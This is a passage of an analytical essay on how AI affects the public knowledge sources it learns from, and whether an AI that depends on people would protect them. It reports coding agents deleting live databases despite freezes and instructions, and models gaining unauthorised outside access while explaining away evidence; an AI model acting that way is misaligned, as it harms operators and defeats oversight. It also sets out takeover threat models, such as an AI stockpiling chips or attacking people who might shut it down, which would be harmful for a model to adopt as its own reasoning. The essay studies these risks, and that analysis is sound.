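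Old data cannot describe anything that happened later. For a drug that came on the market this year, the original source is a few human reports, which an AI developer has to find among a lot of machine-written text. Stack Overflow banned such text soon after ChatGPT appeared, but Han and colleagues call the enforcement imperfect. Contamination is therefore a problem mainly because it makes new human knowledge harder to find, and the problem gets worse if people publish less of that knowledge.

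### Licences, synthetic data and paid experts

Paying the sites is the most direct remedy. OpenAI agreed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024, and Reddit has sold licences and sued Anthropic over alleged unauthorised use. Reddit's data licensing brought in $36 million in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising, according to PPC Land. Licence fees on that scale would not replace the advertising income if visitors left. Stack Overflow and Wikipedia have less bargaining power because their licences already let anyone reuse the text on certain conditions.

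Licence fees go to a site's owner, not to the unpaid contributors who write its content. Stack Overflow's monthly questions fell by more than three quarters in the year after December 2024, while its partnership with OpenAI was in place. A fee can keep the archive online without giving anyone a reason to add to it. Open-source maintainers would benefit more from fees, since many of them need the money. Koren and colleagues calculate that income per user would have to stay very close to its present level to prevent a large decline.

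Developers have other sources of training data. They hire programmers, doctors and lawyers to write and grade answers. They also use synthetic data, which is text that models produce for training. Synthetic code can be better training data than unchecked model output, because a computer can run the code and discard whatever fails, which adds information the model did not have. No such test can establish what a town council decided last night, so somebody still has to attend the meeting and report on it.

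AI companies also receive many of the questions that people used to post in public. A programmer who pastes in an error message, tries the suggested fix and reports that it failed gives the company roughly the same information that a Stack Overflow thread would have made public. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the model's owner keeps these conversations, which gives large companies an advantage over rivals that rely on public data.

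AI may need the public sites less each year, at least for programming. Models can read a project's source code and manual, write a program and test whether it works. Koren and colleagues note that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from about 2 percent in 2024 to 74 percent by early 2026. The scores may not be strictly comparable, but coding models clearly improved a great deal while new questions on Stack Overflow declined. Other sources have more than made up for any harm this decline may have done to the models.

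### Degradation or replacement

For programmers and AI companies, the decline of Stack Overflow is largely replacement. Most people who stopped posting there did so because they could get answers faster from AI models, which keep improving. The decline is also degradation, because the public site can now supply far less new knowledge and nothing suggests that its contributors will return. A private answer helps the person who asked and perhaps the company's next model, but other people can't read, correct or learn from it as they could with a public one. Students, smaller developers and researchers have lost a shared source of knowledge that AI companies have partly replaced for themselves.

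Wikipedia is at an earlier stage. It has lost visits, and its costs have risen. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) calls the change structural in its draft plan for 2026–27, but there is still little evidence that Wikipedia's articles have become worse. News and reference sites are more exposed because they need advertising income, and no model can replace original reporting by testing its own output.

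No chatbot developer could reverse the loss of visitors on its own. Suppose five companies each answer a fifth of programmers' questions, and one starts sending users to Stack Overflow for a tenth of its questions. Only 2 percent of all the questions would go back to the public site, and fewer if annoyed users switched to a rival. Any company can slow its own crawler or keep an archive of human text. The archive protects its models whatever the others do, but a slower crawler helps a site only a little if the other companies don't slow theirs.

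Google has more power than the others because it handles about 90 percent of the world's searches. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that its AI summaries reduced visits to English Wikipedia by about 100 million a month in 2024, and Google could probably restore many of those visits by switching the summaries off. But it sells advertising inside the summaries, and without them, people who want a quick answer could ask a chatbot instead.

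## Would an AI that depends on people protect what they maintain?

Today's AI systems run on electricity, chips and repairs that people provide, so an AI with goals of its own might seem to have good reason to look after those people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) quote the English writer Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us as much as we depend on the lower animals. Butler's comparison is only partly reassuring, because people keep farm animals alive largely for their own purposes.

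### The argument against sudden extinction

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made a modern version of the argument in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky had warned in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts replied that an AI that caused this would probably doom itself too, for four reasons:

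- AI needs electricity. People run the power plants and make the parts that replace broken ones.
- It needs chips, which last about five to seven years. Only a few companies can carry out each step in making the most advanced ones, and they are scattered around the world.
- Some of the necessary skill is unwritten. Engineers pick it up through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.
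- An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee illustrated the third point in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

A capable AI might work out these skills for itself. But AI Impacts argued that it could not be sure it had them without practice, and that people would notice an AI running its own chip factory far more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI also could not easily persuade or force all the skilled workers to help, because there are so many of them, spread across many countries.

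AI Impacts allowed for two exceptions. An AI without long-term goals might not care about surviving, although it would also have less reason to seize the world's resources. And some people kill others and then themselves, so intelligent agents do not always put survival first.

One reader commented that the AI Impacts essay overstated the obstacles because it never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side. The reader suggested asking what a person with ordinary influence, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, could do beforehand to help an AI keep running without people.

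An AI could, for example, stockpile chips. Suppose a chip lasts six years in use and unused chips keep well in storage. An AI that needed only a tenth of the world's chips at a time could then run for up to 60 years before it had to make new ones. It would still have to keep the power on, but it could put off its hardest manufacturing problem.

*You are Underestimating The Likelihood*, by someone who had worked on Google's data-centre hardware, makes another version of the argument. It says that most people have no idea how often computers break, and that an AI might keep people as a kind of insurance because people and machines face different risks. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was a good argument against suddenly killing people, but not against "gradually automating away all humans".

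Leaving people alive also carries a risk for the AI, which AI Impacts did not weigh. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Nate Soares pointed out that people who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could build another to rival it. If an AI that wanted to survive saw a 30 percent chance of failing to replace human workers, and a 40 percent chance that people would shut it down or build a stronger rival, it would have reason to attack. At present its chance of failing to replace human workers would be close to 100 percent, so the argument against sudden extinction is strong for now.

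### How long AI will need people

Cotra (2026) described in *Self-sufficient AI* when this protection would end. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. With today's technology, it would need robots to maintain power plants, mine quartz, make chips and put up the buildings that house them. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that this might be possible within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening.

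Cotra and Lee disagreed mainly about robots. Cotra suspects that poor software holds robots back more than poor bodies do, and software is improving fast. Lee doubts that robots' hands are good enough, and thinks that wear and repair costs will slow their spread. He expects robots to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while people do the rest. The remaining human work can be hard to eliminate, because a robot that performs 1,000 actions a day and succeeds at 99 percent of them needs help about ten times a day.

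So far, robots can do little of the work that keeps AI running. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed what autonomous robots could do. Some could pick and place goods in warehouses with more than 99 percent reliability, because engineers can design a warehouse around its robots. But none had attempted the full job of connecting the cables inside a desktop computer, and none could assemble flat-pack furniture by itself. Few had shown they could use a skill in a new setting without further training, which Epoch AI considered the main bottleneck.

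There has been progress on that bottleneck. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that robots made by the company Figure completed 56 percent of trials of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9 percent. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments of humanoid robots quadrupled in 2026, but most of the machines are still in labs and showrooms.

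Data centres provide a more direct test, and Meta has been trying out robots there that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat loose components. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports that the cabling robots are slower than human technicians and work under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots cannot yet handle the dense cabling of one of Nvidia's advanced AI systems. Still, one employee thought a successful robot could take over as much as 80 percent of the work in some roles. The former Google worker proposed treating the first fully automated data centre as a warning sign, and Meta's trials suggest that such a data centre is still some way off.

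Full self-sufficiency may matter less than how many people AI needs. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might find enough people it could coerce or who would help willingly. Cotra also finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and stay in control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. They would then have a reason to protect those workers, but not necessarily anyone else.

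An AI could also work to reduce its need for people. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) calls dependence on human-controlled resources "neither binary nor permanent", and describes an AI that cooperates with people while it builds up its own industry in space. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that people will help build the first general-purpose robots, which could then build factories, power plants and more chips. An AI that wants to survive therefore has reason both to look after the people it needs and to stop needing them. On Rapa Nui, rock gardens similarly reduced the islanders' need for palms, though probably nobody planned it.

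### The case for trade and cooperation

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reviews several arguments that people might do well even if AI came to outperform them at everything. One, from the economics writer Noah Smith, relies on comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone less skilled than you can make sense if your own time is worth more elsewhere.

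Suppose an hour of computing earns $100 when an AI uses it for research, and the AI does bookkeeping twice as fast as a person. An hour of human bookkeeping then frees half an hour of computing, so the AI's owner could pay the bookkeeper up to $50 an hour. The person has a well-paid job because computing is scarce, even though the AI is better at both tasks. But Smith notes that if the land and energy that support the bookkeeper could supply more than half an hour of computing for each hour the person works, the owner would earn more by using them for computing.

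Other writers rely on law. The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could live on income from what they own, as retirees do, if people and AIs accept the same laws. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would let AIs own property and make contracts, so that AIs and people could both benefit from repeated trade. But they exclude the most capable AIs, which may need nothing from people. Matthew Barnett is more optimistic about such AIs and argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them.

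The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, argued that a powerful AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people. He guessed that killing everyone would increase the resources it could eventually use by between a trillionth and a billionth, because the universe contains so much besides Earth. Keeping Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month. Even a slight concern for people could therefore be enough to save them. People already devote a much larger share of their resources to things like protecting the environment.

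Soares doubts that an AI would care about people. He thinks making it care even a little is almost as hard as alignment, the whole problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Christiano thinks there are many ways an AI could end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it. This is a serious reason for hope, but it would apply equally to an AI that had never needed people.

Mohseni built a model to find out how well need alone would protect people. An AI that cares nothing about them divides the world's resources with them. If people cooperate, the AI's output is proportional to the share of resources it keeps. If they do not, it can use everything but produces only a fraction θ of its full output. Giving people a share x therefore benefits the AI only if:

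1 − x > θ

The AI would give people a share of at most 1 − θ. In Mohseni's equations, people need a share of 1/s to be as well off as they were before AI, where s is how many times more productive AI makes the resources people hold.

| Output the AI could manage without people (θ) | Most it would give people | Enough if people need 20% (s = 5)? | Enough if people need 5% (s = 20)? |
|---|---|---|---|
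| 50% | 50% | yes | yes |
| 90% | 10% | no | yes |
| 97% | 3% | no | no |
| 100% | 0 | no | no |

An AI a thousand times more capable than people would still pay them well if it could do little without them. Economic growth also helps people, because they can live well on a smaller share of output. But once the AI can produce everything without them, growth gives it no reason to leave them anything.

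The table shows the most that people could hope for. An AI that bargains well might pay only enough to keep them working, which could leave them worse off than before. Competition makes this worse, because groups that can provide the same labour undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal.

People could also protect their share by threatening the AI with heavy losses in a conflict. Mohseni expects such threats to become less effective as the AI's output grows. Mohseni also concedes that an AI could leave people no worse off if it got what it wanted without taking from them, but thinks this unlikely for an AI that can always use more land and energy. The model assumes, rather than proves, that AI will need people less as it improves. New tasks for people could keep appearing, and trade might then protect them for a long time.

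### Skill without care

All these arguments assume that an AI understands the effects of its actions and takes them into account, which current AI agents do not always do. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent changes.

In April 2026 another coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, but the company eventually got its data back.

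Anthropic described more serious cases in a September 2026 assessment. During security tests, four of its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic identified two recurring problems: recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, a tendency to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real.

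In the worst incident, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed other copies of the model individual pieces of the evidence it had seen, without the earlier steps of the task, and those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but tended not to when doing so would have meant stopping work. In reruns, stronger hints that the systems were real did little to change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

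An AI that depended on people could fail in a similar way. It might correctly state that a power station needs its operators and still explain away signs that its own work was driving them out. The models that exhausted a shared pool after correctly answering questions about conservation also failed to act on what they knew.

None of the models in these incidents relied on what it harmed, so the incidents cannot show whether an AI would be more careful with a system it needed. They are good evidence only that technically skilled models are not necessarily careful. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The behaviour has also become less common. In a simulated version of one task, the model from the worst incident took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models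 behaved in these ways about 30 percent of the time.

### A gamble worth taking every time

Even an AI that knew exactly how much it depended on people might repeatedly put their work at risk. Suppose that a service people provide, such as a reliable power supply, is worth 10 to an AI in each period, and that the AI has a discount factor of 0.95. In every period it can also take a risk that gains it an extra 50, perhaps by running the power plants without a break for maintenance. Each time, there is a 20 percent chance that the service ends for good from the next period on, and the offers end with it. The two policies are worth:

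always refusing = 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200

always accepting = (10 + 50) / (1 − 0.95 × 0.8) = 250

The AI does better on average by accepting every gamble. Compared with never gambling, a single gamble gains it 50 and loses it an average of 38 in future service. But the service has only an 80 percent chance of surviving each gamble, so its chance of surviving ten is about 11 percent (0.8^10).

| Discount factor | Value of always refusing | Value of always accepting |
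|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 214 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 250 |
| 0.97 | 333 | 268 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 288 |

The AI switches from accepting to refusing at a discount factor of about 0.96. A sufficiently patient AI refuses, so AI Impacts was right to stress long-term goals. But AI Impacts' argument was about one enormous risk, that of killing everyone at once. An AI that would never take that risk might still accept a long series of smaller ones.

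Long-term goals do not guarantee patience either. Suppose an AI expects a 5 percent chance in each period that its developer will replace it with a model that has different goals. If its goals can advance only while it is running, it has reason to value a gain 5 percent less for each period of delay, which is a discount factor of 0.95. An AI trained to complete one task might give no weight to anything that happens afterwards, much as yearly targets gave Soviet whaling crews little reason to spare whales.

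### Rivalry between AIs

Several AIs that relied on the same people would face the same problem as boats that share a fish stock, or AI companies that draw visitors away from the websites they learn from.

Christiano thinks that conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Moving a few days faster would hardly change the AIs' total resources, but it could give one of them a much larger share. An AI competing for that share might take land or energy that people needed, even if every AI would have preferred to leave people alone.

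Lo and Zhao studied a slower kind of rivalry, in which some AI lineages spread faster than others. A lineage is a family of copies that share the same software and infrastructure. Each copy either does something useful for people, which slows its own spread, or puts all its resources into replication. If the useful work makes people healthier or more numerous, every lineage benefits, including those that contribute nothing. The lineages that contribute nothing then outcompete the helpful ones, even though both depend on people.

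Helping can still pay if people reward the AIs that do it. In the model, a failure sometimes hits a whole lineage at once, and people prefer to restore the copies that have helped them. If people always recognise those copies, Lo and Zhao's equations imply that the most successful lineage is one in which:

share of copies that help = p/c − (1 − p)a

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, c is the fraction of its growth that a copy gives up by helping, and a is the lineage's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.2, half the copies help when the lineage cannot repair itself (a = 0). The share that helps falls to about 28 percent when a = 0.25 and to zero when a is a little over 0.5, well before the AI can manage entirely without people.

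Human mistakes also weaken the effect. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, people judged AI copies correctly 80 percent of the time, and the AIs could not repair themselves. Only 20 percent of the copies helped people, who needed 32 percent to keep their population growing as AI spread. The AIs multiplied and the human population shrank. Soon there were too few people to restore the AIs after failures, so the AI population collapsed and the human population recovered. Total dependence kept the AIs from wiping people out, but it did not prevent great losses on both sides.

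When Lo and Zhao gave the AIs some ability to repair themselves, the result depended on when failures occurred. People reached lasting growth within ten generations in 52 percent of 1,000 runs. The numbers are illustrative, and developers now decide which models to copy, so real selection may work very differently. The model is more useful for showing that mutual need rewards good behaviour only if somebody can identify that behaviour. Identifying it takes effort that benefits everyone, as it did when farmers watched Valencia's canals.

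### Harm that nobody decides to cause

People could also lose their protection without any conflict. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs a lot of cooperation. In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century, and consumers, who get most of their money from work, account for about 70 percent of spending.

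If AI did most of the work, these ties would weaken. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care what voters wanted. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that did not, so even managers who disliked the trend would have to follow it. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people might remain comfortable for a while as they lost influence. Later, businesses run by AI could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggled to afford necessities.

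Kulveit and colleagues see society's dependence on people as an important protection. They note that even the cruellest past societies needed people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. They worry that AI would remove that protection. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. The objection is reasonable, because people would keep much of their bargaining power if progress stalled when robots could do 95 percent of the work in most jobs. But some of the damage could begin long before automation was complete.

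Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. Suppose that chip technicians train for ten years and then work for thirty, and that everyone stops entering the profession because robots seem to be on the way. The number of qualified technicians stays the same for ten years, because existing trainees replace those who retire. Then it falls each year by a thirtieth of its original size. If the robots still have not arrived, an AI that depends on the technicians might restart recruitment as soon as their numbers drop, but the new recruits would need ten years to qualify, and a third of the technicians would be gone by then.
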